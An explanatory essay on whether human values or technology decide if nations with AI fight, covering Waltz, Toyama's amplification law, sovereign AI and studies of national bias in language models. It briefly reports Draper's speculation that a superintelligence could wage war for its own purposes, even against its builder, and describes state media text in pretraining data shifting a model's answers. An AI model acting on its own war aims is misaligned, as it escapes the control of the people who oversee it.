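# Whether human values or the technology decides if nations with AI systems fight or cooperate

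## The question and the terms it needs

The United States, Britain and China all have nuclear weapons, and all three are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces and intelligence services. Yet the United States treats Britain as an ally and plans for a possible war with China. Scholars of international relations have long asked why relationships between similarly equipped countries differ so much. The new version of this question is whether human values or the technology determines if nations with powerful AI systems fight or cooperate.

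The political scientist Alexander Wendt (1995) addressed an older form of this question in *Constructing International Politics*. He argued that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. In his view, a weapon explains nothing unless we know the relationship between the two sides, and their friendship or enmity comes from expectations built up through past dealings.

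The comparison between Britain and China is harder to interpret, because China differs from Britain in size, wealth and the strength of its AI industry as well as in its form of government. Somebody who thinks values decide will point to the difference in government, while somebody who thinks power decides will point to the others. No higher authority could settle a quarrel between the United States and either country, so the lack of one cannot explain why the two relationships differ, though it may well be part of the reason the relationship with China is dangerous.

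### Three causes

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from running together values, structure and technology.

Values are what people want and what they would give up to get it. Populations, governments and AI developers all have values, and these may differ. For example, a population may want peace while its government wants a neighbour's territory. Developers' values matter because their choices shape what a national AI system will do. A national AI system is one built or governed mainly within one country and used by that country's government, military or public. According to *United States, China or Russia*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, competing powers are embedding their own values in AI. In *The Middle Kingdom Vs. Silicon Valley*, Berggruen and Gardels expect generative AI to amplify clashes over those values.

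Structure is the situation states are in, above all the lack of any authority over them. Inside a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can impose a safety rule on every competitor at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, note that no such authority exists between countries. But they use "structure" more broadly, to mean all the incentives people face when they decide, including those a technology creates. Their example is the First World War. On a prominent account that historians still debate, the interlocking schedules of Europe's railways forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. It seems better to count two causes here. The railways set the deadline for mobilising, and governments feared missing it because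 no one could hold all the armies back.

Technology, the remaining cause, is a broad category that covers what AI makes possible, what it speeds up and what it makes hard to verify. Horowitz (2018) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that AI is an "enabler", closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. Some uses bear directly on war, such as better tracking of missiles and submarines, which might let one state destroy another's nuclear forces before they could retaliate.

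A remark by the former American defence official Bob Work, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, shows how easily the causes combine in a single decision. Work thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". The reluctance is a value, the speed is a property of the technology, and the worry that an adversary will go first, with nobody to stop it, is structural.

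### Waltz's three levels

The standard classification of explanations for war comes from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. In *Man, the State and War*, Waltz (1959) sorted them by whether they place the main cause in individuals, in the internal make-up of states, or in the international system. He called these the first, second and third "images". In a 2001 preface, he explained that he preferred "images" to "levels" because people who speak of levels slip into thinking that they may pick whichever one suits the subject.

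A first-image explanation traces war to human nature or human behaviour, as John Milton did in blaming "the perverseness of our folly". A second-image explanation traces it to bad states. The English liberal Richard Cobden, speaking at Leeds in 1849, thought that the danger of war came from the despotisms of Russia and Austria, and that self-governing peoples would restrain their governments. But a few years later England fought Russia without having been attacked. The third image, which Waltz drew mainly from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, traces war to the condition of states that live side by side with no government over them. Even a state that wants peace may then have to consider striking first, because its rival may be stronger later.

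Waltz did not think that one image could explain war on its own. An analogy with bank robbery shows how the images combine. Wanting a million dollars does not make a person rob a bank, but if robbing banks were easier, such wants would lead to far more robberies. The want is the efficient cause, which sets off the particular act, and weak law enforcement is the permissive cause, which lets such acts happen. The permissive cause is always present among states, so wars occur "because there is nothing to prevent them", while the efficient causes of any given war lie in particular people and governments.

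Of Waltz's three images, values belong to the first two (individuals and states) and structure to the third (the international system). Technology has no image of its own. Waltz mentioned it mostly to warn against predictions that an invention would end war. Alfred Nobel thought dynamite would do so, and Benjamin Franklin had similar hopes for the balloon. New weapons may make some people want peace more and give others a stronger reason to attack quickly.

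In a later essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz observed that students of international politics have typically inferred outcomes from the attributes of the actors. Concluding that nations will be at peace because they have peaceful values is an inference of this kind. *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009), a close re-reading of the book, found conceptual and logical errors in Waltz's argument for putting the third image first. Wendt objected that "possibility is not probability": the lack of a world government makes war possible between any two states, but war between most of them remains very unlikely. Despite both criticisms, explanations can still be sorted by level, because doing so doesn't require ranking the levels.

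### What it means for peace to "depend on" something

Whether peace depends on values is a question about causes. If one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way should change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this test with a barometer. Barometer readings and storms go together because air pressure causes both, so moving the needle by hand does not bring on a storm.

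The test for AI and war is therefore to vary values and technology one at a time, holding the other fixed, and see whether the chance of war changes. Values decide if only changing the values makes a difference, and technology decides if only changing the technology does. Structure must be varied separately, for example by adding an authority that can enforce agreements.

The half of the question about values has to specify whose values change. Waltz pointed out that Hitler became more belligerent as the Western democracies became more inclined to peace in the 1930s, and that a single major country's turn to pacifism might bring peace nearer or might hasten a war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective starts from a related assumption, that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. So if a change of values in one country leaves the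 danger unchanged, values may still matter, because reducing the danger may take a change in both countries.

Another difficulty is that a change made to test one factor must affect the outcome only through that factor. Patients who take a useless drug may recover because they expect to, and a careless experimenter will credit the drug. Similarly, a government that acquires a decisive weapon may begin to want things it used to think were out of reach. The new technology might then lead to war by changing the government's values.

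Researchers can't run experiments on real countries, so they use historical comparisons, mathematical models and simulated crises. Each method holds some factors fixed better than others.

The two halves of the test may also give different answers in different places. Take some made-up figures for the chance of war between two countries over ten years:

| | Older weapons | Fast AI-enabled weapons |
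|---|---|---|
| Friendly pair | 1% | 1% |
| Hostile pair | 5% | 20% |

With the older weapons, hostility adds 4 percentage points to the risk. With the newer ones it adds 19. Somebody who studied only the friendly pair would conclude that the technology is harmless, and somebody who studied only the hostile pair would conclude that it quadruples the danger. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one cause depends on the level of the other. If H stands for hostility and T for the new technology, each equal to 0 or 1, then

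risk = 1 + 4H + 0T + 15HT (in percentage points),

and the last term, which counts only when both are present, does most of the damage.

"Which cause matters more?" can be a poor question when the causes interact. *A perspective on interaction effects in genetic association studies* works through a case in which a gene variant and an exposure affect a trait only when a person has both. If 30% of people carry the variant and 70% are exposed, the usual accounting for an effect of a given size attributes 2.56% of the variation in the trait to the variant, 0.47% to the exposure and 1.10% to their interaction. Neither has any effect without the other, and the variant's share is larger than the exposure's only because the variant is rarer.

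*Diversity and its causes* recounts the biologist Richard Lewontin's general lesson that the share attributed to each cause depends on the mix of cases in the sample. By the same reasoning, if every great power has advanced AI but only some of them are enemies, hostility will look like the main cause of war. The technology will look like the main cause if they are all enemies but only some have AI.

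### Determinism and the neutral tool

Technological determinism is the view that a technology's properties shape society and politics largely regardless of what people want. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand mill produced a society under feudal lords and the steam mill produced a society under industrial capitalists.

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, tried to explain how a mill could do that. The hand-mill needed craftsmen, who could work at home and keep their own hours. The steam-mill needed less skilled workers in one building, supervised by managers and working to the machinery's timetable. Whatever owners and workers wanted, they had to organise themselves in roughly this way to use steam. But Heilbroner also recognised that the Soviet Union had much the same machines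 as the capitalist countries and a different political order. The steam-mill therefore seems to produce a society with industrial managers without determining whether capitalists or commissars employ them. Heilbroner settled for a "soft determinism", and set aside the effect of military technology on political history, which is the part that matters most for war.

Some people reason about AI in the same way. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* gives the example of a video lecture that US Senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025, titled "AI could wipe out the working class". Sanders never mentions technological determinism, but the title presents AI as the thing that acts.

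The opposite view is that technology is a neutral tool and only its uses are good or bad. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, illustrates this with a knife, which someone can use to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has given the fullest defence of this view. He argues that if an artefact contained values in any serious sense, we should be able to find them in it, but an engineer's drawing of a bridge shows heights and materials, not values.

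Miller replies that one can sometimes find them. On Miller's account, an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform well a function that serves the value, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The best-known candidate is a set of low bridges on Long Island. The planner Robert Moses allegedly built them so that buses could not pass, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches, though historians dispute the story.

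The aircraft carrier is a better example of a neutral tool in military history. The British navy invented it in 1918 and, because it was the world's best at fighting with battleships, saw carrier planes as spotters for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a floating airfield and transformed naval war. Horowitz concludes that the effect of a new technology often depends at least as much on how organisations adopt it as on its raw characteristics. The machine gun, another of Horowitz's cases, fits neither extreme. It helped the attacker when only one side had it, but when both sides did, it combined with barbed wire to help produce the stalemate of the trenches.

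Calling a technology "neutral" can mean that it contains no values or that it has no effect on what people do with it, and people confuse the two. A knife may contain no values and still make a quarrel deadlier. Someone can therefore agree with Pitt about values in artefacts and also believe that AI will change how often countries fight. The neutral-tool view also faces a complication peculiar to AI. Danaher (2017), in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, pointed out that this view would lose its appeal if a technology developed preferences of its own and acted on them.

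### How developers make a language model

Many of the AI systems in this debate are language models, programs that produce text and, increasingly, carry out tasks. Developers make them in two stages. In pre-training, the developer has the program predict the next word, or piece of a word, throughout an enormous body of text, and adjusts the program's internal numbers after each prediction to make the right answer more likely. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it is not yet a dependable assistant. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's answers with examples of good replies, ratings of the model's own replies and rewards for completing tasks. A nation's values could enter during pre-training, through the language and opinions in the text, or during post-training, through the developer's decisions about which answers to reward.

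### The answers on offer

The main theories differ in which cause they treat as decisive.

- According to the value amplification argument, AI increases a nation's power to act on the values it already has without changing them, so peace depends on what those values are.
- Theories of democratic restraint make peace depend on whether ordinary people, who bear the costs of war, can hold back the leaders who would start one.
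- In structural theory the lack of any authority above states keeps war possible whatever they value, partly through the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make others less safe and lead them to arm.
- Bargaining theory finds the danger in shifts of power, because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain and its rival may prefer to fight now.
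- In Dafoe's account of technological determinism, military and economic competition pushes states to adopt whatever gives an advantage, and so overrides much of what they would otherwise choose.
- Models of AI arms races make the danger depend jointly on enmity, meaning how much worse a state judges a rival's success to be than its own, and on how far ahead the leader is.
- Deterrence theory makes peace depend on the threat of a cost greater than any gain, which can restrain states that share no values at all.

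## The argument that AI will amplify national values

People who use value amplification to predict war or peace seldom write out the steps in between. The full argument needs four premises:

1. Nations will have AI systems of their own.
2. These systems will take on the values of the people and government behind them.
3. AI will increase a nation's power to act on those values without changing them.
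4. Whether nations fight follows from their values.

Conclusion: whether nations with AI fight or cooperate depends on human values.

The argument depends most on premise 4. The first three premises establish only that each nation will be better able to pursue what it wants, which has no bearing on war unless wars come from what nations want. Premise 2 is unnecessary when a general uses AI to find targets, because the software can do this without sharing the general's aims. It matters when officials take an AI system's advice or let it decide for them, because the system's own leanings then affect what the nation does.

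The conclusion can also mean either that values are one of the things that affect whether nations fight or cooperate, or that they are the only thing that does. Even if the premises about AI are true, they seem to support only the weaker claim. In the made-up figures for friendly and hostile pairs of countries, fast AI-enabled weapons endangered only the hostile pair, as a believer in amplification would expect. But the weapons quadrupled that pair's risk of war, so the size of the risk depended on the technology as well as on values.

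Each premise calls for different evidence. Premise 1 depends on who makes and controls the chips and models. Researchers have tested premise 2 by asking language models from different countries moral and political questions. Premise 3 would be false if AI changed what governments want. Studies relevant to this premise examine how AI affects the speed of war, the verification of agreements, and decisions in simulated crises. Assessing premise 4 requires knowing whether public opinion restrains leaders, how peaceful states have come to fight, and how arms races and nuclear deterrence have worked between governments that share few values.

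### Toyama's law of amplification

The argument comes from work on poverty. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist, helped to start Microsoft's research laboratory in India in 2005. *Are we doomed by AI?* (Hindi, 2026) recounts that Toyama spent more than five years there and oversaw or joined more than 50 projects that used digital technology to help poorer communities. Most succeeded as research but had no effect outside it. Toyama looked into why some projects made a difference, and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it depended on whether the organisations running them were competent and committed, because dysfunctional ones failed however good their technology was.

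*Can Technology End Poverty?* (Toyama, 2010) calls technology "only a magnifier of human intent and capacity". Toyama's 2015 book *Geek Heresy* names this idea the law of amplification. *Some Insights from a Geek's Heresy* (Newport) quotes the definition: "Like a lever, technology amplifies people's capacities in the direction of their intentions."

The most careful statement is in an academic paper. Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, argues that the effect of technology is multiplicative and not additive. If it were additive, a computer would bring a village roughly the same benefit whoever used it. On Toyama's view, the result is closer to

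effect = intent × capacity × technology,

where intent can be positive or negative. If capacity is close to zero, better technology achieves almost nothing, and if the intent is corrupt, better technology does more harm.

Toyama's main case is the telecentre, a kind of internet café that governments, charities and companies set up in poor villages to speed up development. Enthusiasts thought telecentres might double rural incomes, and some called for one in each of India's 640,000 villages. One telecentre in south India connected a farmer by video to an agricultural expert, whose advice saved an okra crop and more than $100. But most telecentres could not cover their running costs of over $100 a month, and many closed within months or years. Toyama says the best single predictor of success was a capable, motivated person with a stake in the place.

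Giving everyone the same equipment would not remove such differences. Toyama imagines a university researcher and a very poor farmer who each have 24 hours and an internet-connected computer to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more because of their education, contacts and confidence. The better-off also get new technology sooner and are more likely to use it to improve their position, so Toyama expects technology to widen the gap between the strong and the weak.

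The fieldwork gives good support to the modest claim that technology cannot replace missing skill and goodwill, but weaker support to a general law of amplification. Toyama himself describes the research on telecentres as limited in rigour and scale. The argument also risks being circular. If the only evidence that a project's staff were capable is that the project succeeded, no result could count against the law. A proper test would measure capacity and intent before the computers arrive.

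Toyama also applies the principle to violence. He thinks people who say that guns don't kill are right that violence requires somebody who intends it, but he also agrees with their opponents that guns make violence easier, and so magnify an intention that might otherwise have led to less harm. His newspaper article *It may be the age of machines, but it's up to humans* extends the principle to whole countries, to explain why the same internet helps Americans to speak freely, helps to suppress dissent in China and spreads falsehoods in Russia.

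These national examples concern what happens inside each country, so they are limited evidence about war between countries. A telecentre has no opponent, but when two governments both become more powerful, what either achieves depends on what the other does. A law about one user and one tool doesn't cover that. Toyama listed how amplified forces interact as one of the questions researchers still had to answer.

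A different problem is that his evidence on television conflicts with premise 3, according to which a technology's users keep the values they had. He accepts that cable television has helped to empower rural women in India and that programmes with urban values shift attitudes in the countryside. He could reply that television amplified the intentions of the people who made the programmes, but the viewers' values still changed.

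Toyama regards AI as "no exception" to the law. *Toyama* (2023), a news item from the University of Michigan School of Information, where he teaches, gives some of his examples. ChatGPT helps honest writers brainstorm and bad students cheat, while face recognition helps responsible police catch suspects but leads careless police to arrest innocent people. He concludes that people should change the underlying human forces through law, culture and social norms, rather than look for the solution in technology itself.

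In his 2026 interview with Hindi, Toyama thought the worst thing, apart from "rogue AI-type scenarios", was people's failure to see that getting everything they want is not good for them. They lose something, for example, when ChatGPT writes their first drafts. Neither possibility fits the law well, because a rogue system would act on intentions that no human has, and a person who leaves the writing to a machine may become a different sort of person.

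### Recent versions of the argument

More recent writers have applied similar ideas to conflict between nations, but they disagree about how values get into AI and what happens next.

*Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026), from the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, warns that differences in national data rules could divide the world's data into "ideological data silos". The European Union restricts the transfer of personal data to protect privacy, China controls the information that enters and leaves the country, and the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. A model trained only on data approved by its country's government would absorb that country's prejudices about its rivals, and officials and citizens who relied on the model would trust those rivals less. In a military headquarters, biased outputs might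 even lead to an escalation that nobody wanted.

This differs greatly from Toyama's lever, because AI here changes people's attitudes, contrary to premise 3, and could lead to a war that neither side's values favoured, contrary to premise 4. The think tank's case is also much stronger for China than for Europe. China forbids generative AI from producing content that violates its "core socialist values", which directly affects a model's political answers. European privacy law mainly protects personal data, and removing somebody's medical or shopping records seems unlikely to make a model suspicious of China. The think tank presents no test of existing models, so its prediction is a conjecture.

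Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, worries more about politicians than about data. Researchers might try to give an artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical system more intelligent than humans, goals that all of humanity could accept. But Draper expects national leaders to interfere and impose their own ideologies, such as Xi Jinping Thought in China, nostalgia for empire in Russia or nostalgia for a mythical 1950s in the United States. A state might then use the system to fight for global domination, or the system might go to war for its own purposes, perhaps against the state that built it.

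Draper's remedy is a treaty under which states would formally stop declaring war and seek to end current wars. He draws on research finding that Britain and the United States ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions partly out of self-interest and partly to look like respectable members of international society. A peace treaty might restrain governments for the same reasons. Draper suggests that it might also influence a superintelligence that makes its own decisions, presumably by giving it evidence that people want peace.

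History gives some support to the hope about governments, but the hope about a superintelligence is speculation. A system that politicians have altered to win wars has no obvious reason to respect a treaty those politicians are breaking. And if a superintelligence can go to war for its own purposes, human values no longer determine whether there is peace.

Another version of the argument blames the people who develop AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI may soon help individuals make biological weapons and help governments watch everything their citizens do. He especially worries about China taking the lead in AI, because its government is autocratic. One critic replies that the technology is less dangerous than its developers' belief in nationalism and free-market capitalism. On this view, Amodei should ask whether China is aggressive abroad,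 because a government can repress its own people without threatening other countries.

Premise 4 leaves open which values lead to war, and the distinction between autocracy and aggression helps to clarify this. But the same critic warns that steps the United States takes in self-defence may look like aggression to China and set off an arms race. This is the security dilemma, so the critic's case relies on structure as well as values.

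### Three meanings of "amplify"

These arguments conflate three effects that AI might have. It might give nations more power to act on their attitudes, strengthen those attitudes, or drive different nations' attitudes further apart. Premise 3 is about the first effect, while the Policy Center for the New South is mostly concerned with the other two.

A small example shows why it matters which one people mean. Suppose that countries A and B each have an attitude towards the other, on a scale from −10 (bitterly hostile) to +10 (devoted). A starts at −3 and B at −1. Either will attack if its attitude falls to −6 or below. Now let AI triple one thing at a time:

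| What AI triples | A's attitude | B's attitude | Power of each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | −1 | 1 | No attack |
| Power to act | −3 | −1 | 3 | No attack, but any war would be far more destructive |
| Strength of feeling | −9 | −3 | 1 | A attacks |
| Differences between nations | −5 | +1 | 1 | No attack, and B becomes friendly |

In the last row, the average of −3 and −1 is −2, and each country is 1 point away from it. Tripling that distance puts A at −5 and B at +1.

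Wider differences can also turn a friend into an enemy. If A starts at +3 and B at +1, tripling their distance from the average of +2 moves them to +5 and −1. Stronger feeling cannot do this, because three times a positive number is still positive. The three meanings would also show up differently in opinion polls. If AI only adds power, people's views of the rival country should not change.

The rule for attacking in this example favors the value amplification argument because it leaves out power. A real government would probably consider its chance of winning. Suppose instead that A attacks when its hostility, multiplied by its power relative to B's, reaches 6. Before AI, the figure is 3 × 1 = 3. If both countries triple their power, the ratio stays at 1 and A does not attack. If only A gets the new technology, the figure rises to 3 × 3 = 9 and A attacks. A's attitude is −3 throughout,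 so by the test of changing one factor at a time, the technology made the difference. The technology could not have led to war without A's hostility, but the same hostility had not led to war before AI.

### How national is "sovereign AI"?

Premise 1 is reasonable for the United States and China but doubtful for almost every other country. Governments that want their own AI usually call this "AI sovereignty" or "sovereign AI". The Policy Center for the New South defines it as a country's ability and willingness to develop the whole AI "stack" with its own resources. The stack includes electricity, raw materials, chips, data centres, data, models and applications. An advanced economy would have to invest trillions of dollars to lead in all of these, so many countries concentrate on cheaper parts, such as rules about data.

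South Korea has pledged 100 trillion won ($68.5 billion) to its AI plans. Brazil has budgeted 23 billion reais ($4.4 billion) and wants advanced language models in Brazilian Portuguese that reflect the country's culture. Malaysia aims for a self-reliant AI industry, but its data centres use chips from the American company Nvidia. According to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, have been among the main promoters of the term "AI sovereignty" since 2024, and among its main beneficiaries.

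Even the United States isn't fully sovereign on a strict definition. Nvidia designs its chips in America, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. But the United States does have influence over its suppliers, which it has used to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

Sovereignty over AI is a matter of degree. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that states may seek to control some parts of the AI stack while depending on foreign suppliers for others. For countries behind the leaders, adopting AI quickly may matter more than owning it.

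How foreign technology affects the value amplification argument depends on which part comes from abroad. A foreign chip does not affect the opinions in a model's output, but its supplier can limit what a country is able to do. Quartz notes that American export controls on advanced chips give Washington leverage over every country that wants to build AI infrastructure. Foreign cloud services expose a country's data. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that governments are concerned about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets the authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to provide access to data.

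A foreign model is a more serious problem for premise 2, because its answers may reflect the values of the country that made it. The Policy Center for the New South fears that reliance on such models could pull public opinion in developing countries towards either the United States or China. AI would then change the values of the nations that use it.

A country can avoid some of this by doing its own post-training on an open model, which others are allowed to download and modify. The number of countries that will have that choice is uncertain. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a future in which a few leading companies pull far ahead and American technology becomes central to the world economy and international security. Alternatively, open models might stay competitive for most purposes, and countries could use them to build a "third stack" separate from the American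 and Chinese ones. Premise 1 would then be true of many more nations.

Most countries will have AI systems that they control in some respects and foreigners control in others. This could make the argument easier to test. Suppose two neighbours in a border dispute both rely on the same American model. Any difference in how they behave towards each other could not come from different values in their AI, so it would have to come from their people, their governments or their situation.

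### Two nations that want peace

The hardest case for premise 4 is one where the other premises all hold and nobody wants a war. For example, the people and governments of two neighbouring nations, North and South, might all be content to keep their present border for ever. Each nation has built powerful AI with its own chips and data, and its AI shares its wish for peace. The AI makes both nations much better at whatever they decide to do, including finding and destroying each other's weapons.

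Neither North nor South can see the other's intentions. North knows that it wants peace, but it can observe only South's data centres, drones and friendly speeches. If South were planning an attack, it would have the same data centres and drones, and it would probably make the same speeches.

According to the value amplification argument, the two nations will stay at peace because both want peace and AI makes them better at getting what they want. More powerful AI should therefore make the peace more secure.

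Now suppose North's generals tell their president that South may be able to disable North's defences within a year. They ask for a system that could disable South's defences first. The president still wants peace, and so does South. Should the president approve the system, and what will South do when it finds out?

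## Whether AI systems carry the values of the country that builds them

In the example of North and South, each AI shared its nation's wish for peace. Premise 2 of the value amplification argument similarly assumes that real countries' AI systems take on the values of the people and government behind them. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving the same questions to language models from different countries, mostly China and the United States.

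Their results seem contradictory because "values" has two meanings. The word can refer to general morals, such as how much loyalty matters compared with equality, or to a position on a particular dispute, such as the one over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. A Chinese model might follow Beijing's position on Taiwan but share few of the Chinese public's morals.

### General morals

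In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two moral surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. In the first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate how well each of 36 statements describes them, such as that children should learn to be loyal to their country. The second was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can ever be justified.

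Each model took each survey 20 times under six conditions. The researchers asked the questions in English or Chinese, and either told the model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or didn't mention nationality. They compared the answers with those of about 500 people from each country for the first survey and more than 2,300 from each for the second.

Some people give high ratings to everything. The researchers therefore rescaled each set of answers to have an average of zero, and measured how well the pattern of a model's ratings matched the pattern of a person's. The measure is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. (After the rescaling, it is the same as an ordinary correlation.)

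On both the World Values Survey and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, whichever country they came from. On the World Values Survey questions, their answers matched Americans' better by about 0.30. This gap was only slightly smaller for Chinese models (roughly 0.285) than for American ones (roughly 0.315). On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference to the gap. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese moved its answers slightly closer to those of Chinese people, but neither changed the match by much more than 0.04.

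The Moral Foundations Questionnaire does not distinguish Americans from Chinese people very well. The average Chinese answers matched individual Americans slightly better than individual Chinese people, though every model matched the Americans better by a much larger margin. A bigger limitation for the question of war is that the World Values Survey lacks Chinese answers to some of its questions about security and political regimes, so the comparison left those subjects out. On the morals that the surveys do cover, premise 2 is false for the Chinese models, because their answers are closer to those of the American public than to those of the Chinese public.

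### Whom the models help

A model's statements about loyalty may not predict how it responds to users' requests. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones, refuse requests involving power. The settings ranged from offices and markets to government and diplomacy. When the requests mentioned no nationalities, the models refused 3.1% of those in which the user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% of those in which the user wanted to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of those in which the user wanted to take that power for themselves.

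The researchers then added nationalities, so the same request might come from an American user with a Chinese rival or a Chinese user with an American rival. If models favored the country that built them, they would refuse more often when the party who stood to lose was from that country.

The researchers expected to find this but did not. Models from both countries were slightly more likely to help against the American side. When a user wanted another party to lose power, the odds of a refusal were 17% lower if that party was from the United States or one of its allies than if it was from China or one of China's allies. The models also favoured American users who wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone else. These biases are small. Refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points.

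With only 12 models from each country, the study could have missed a modest difference between the two groups. The requests that included nationalities were all in English, and none concerned Taiwan or any other real dispute between the two governments.

### Positions on real disputes

The developer's country makes a clear difference on disputes that matter to the Chinese government. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested five Chinese models, five American ones and one from the French company Mistral. It covered seven topics in two languages and repeated each question 64 times, which gave 19,712 responses.

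Language models tend to agree with whatever a user says, which can look like a political opinion. Guey and colleagues removed this effect by asking each question in two opposite forms and averaging the scores, which range from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American). For example, a model scores +1 if it agrees that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. The researchers then swap "preserve" and "undermine". A model with a consistent position now disagrees and scores +1 again, so it averages +1. A model that agrees with both versions scores +1 and then −1, so it averages 0.

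All five Chinese models came out on the pro-China side, from −0.35 for GLM to −1.19 for DeepSeek. The American models ranged from −0.28 for Gemini to +0.52 for GPT-4o-mini, and Mistral was close to zero. The difference between the two groups depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | Chinese models | American models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance of the dollar | −1.16 | −1.02 | 0.14 |
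| Trade and tariffs | −0.77 | −0.39 | 0.38 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.03 | +0.87 | 0.84 |
| Belt and Road, China's foreign infrastructure programme | −0.72 | +0.23 | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | −0.94 | +0.14 | 1.08 |
| Xinjiang | −0.99 | +0.19 | 1.18 |
| Taiwan | −0.68 | +0.82 | 1.50 |

Even the American models' answers favored China on the dollar. The groups differed most on Taiwan, Xinjiang and the South China Sea, where Beijing considers its sovereignty at stake. A war might start over these subjects, so disagreements about them matter more to the value amplification argument than disagreements about divorce.

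The researchers collected 19,712 responses, but the evidence for any single row is limited because they used only one underlying question per topic and varied the phrases before and after it. The Taiwan figures, for example, rest on one proposition and its reversal. The researchers also tested only one model from each Chinese developer, so they cannot separate the effect of a model being Chinese from the effect of it being made by DeepSeek or Alibaba.

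The language of the question mattered about as much as the developer's country. All 11 models were more pro-China in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points. The shift in Portuguese was only 0.12 points, so most of the effect is specific to Mandarin.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, found regional differences without asking models for their opinions. In late 2024 they had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model rated, in a new conversation, how favourable its own description was. American models writing in English were more favourable than Chinese models writing in Chinese to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.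 Part of that contrast must come from the language, because the comparison changed both the language and the developer's country.

Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini gave more favourable descriptions of figures who stood for equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was closer to China and Russia and Alibaba's Qwen was closer to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest this is because Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba wants customers and a reputation abroad. "The values of the country" therefore only loosely describes what they measured, since companies in one country make different choices.

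### How a national outlook gets into the text

These comparisons show that models differ, but not why. The cause matters because it determines whose values a model picks up and who could change them.

A country's values can first enter an AI system during pre-training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for the Chinese government's writing in CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use for training. They compared its Chinese documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 200,000 more from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million of the documents shared long passages with this material. That is only 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention some leaders and political institutions,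 the share was as high as 24%. Blocking official websites would not remove most of the material, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues did additional pre-training on copies of Llama 2, an open American model trained on little Chinese text. They trained each copy on one of three kinds of text: news that the government had scripted, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or a random sample of Chinese web pages. Each copy then went through the same post-training in English.

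Training on any of the three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the Chinese government when the researchers questioned it in Chinese, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. When asked about China's political system, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 random web pages both answered that China is an autocracy. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is a democracy, not an autocracy. This is stronger evidence than comparing finished products, because the researchers changed only the text.

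The researchers could not repeat the experiment on commercial models, but they looked for the same pattern in them. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same political questions, one prompted in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by guessing. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, American models prompted in the local language gave more favourable answers about the government in countries where the press was less free.

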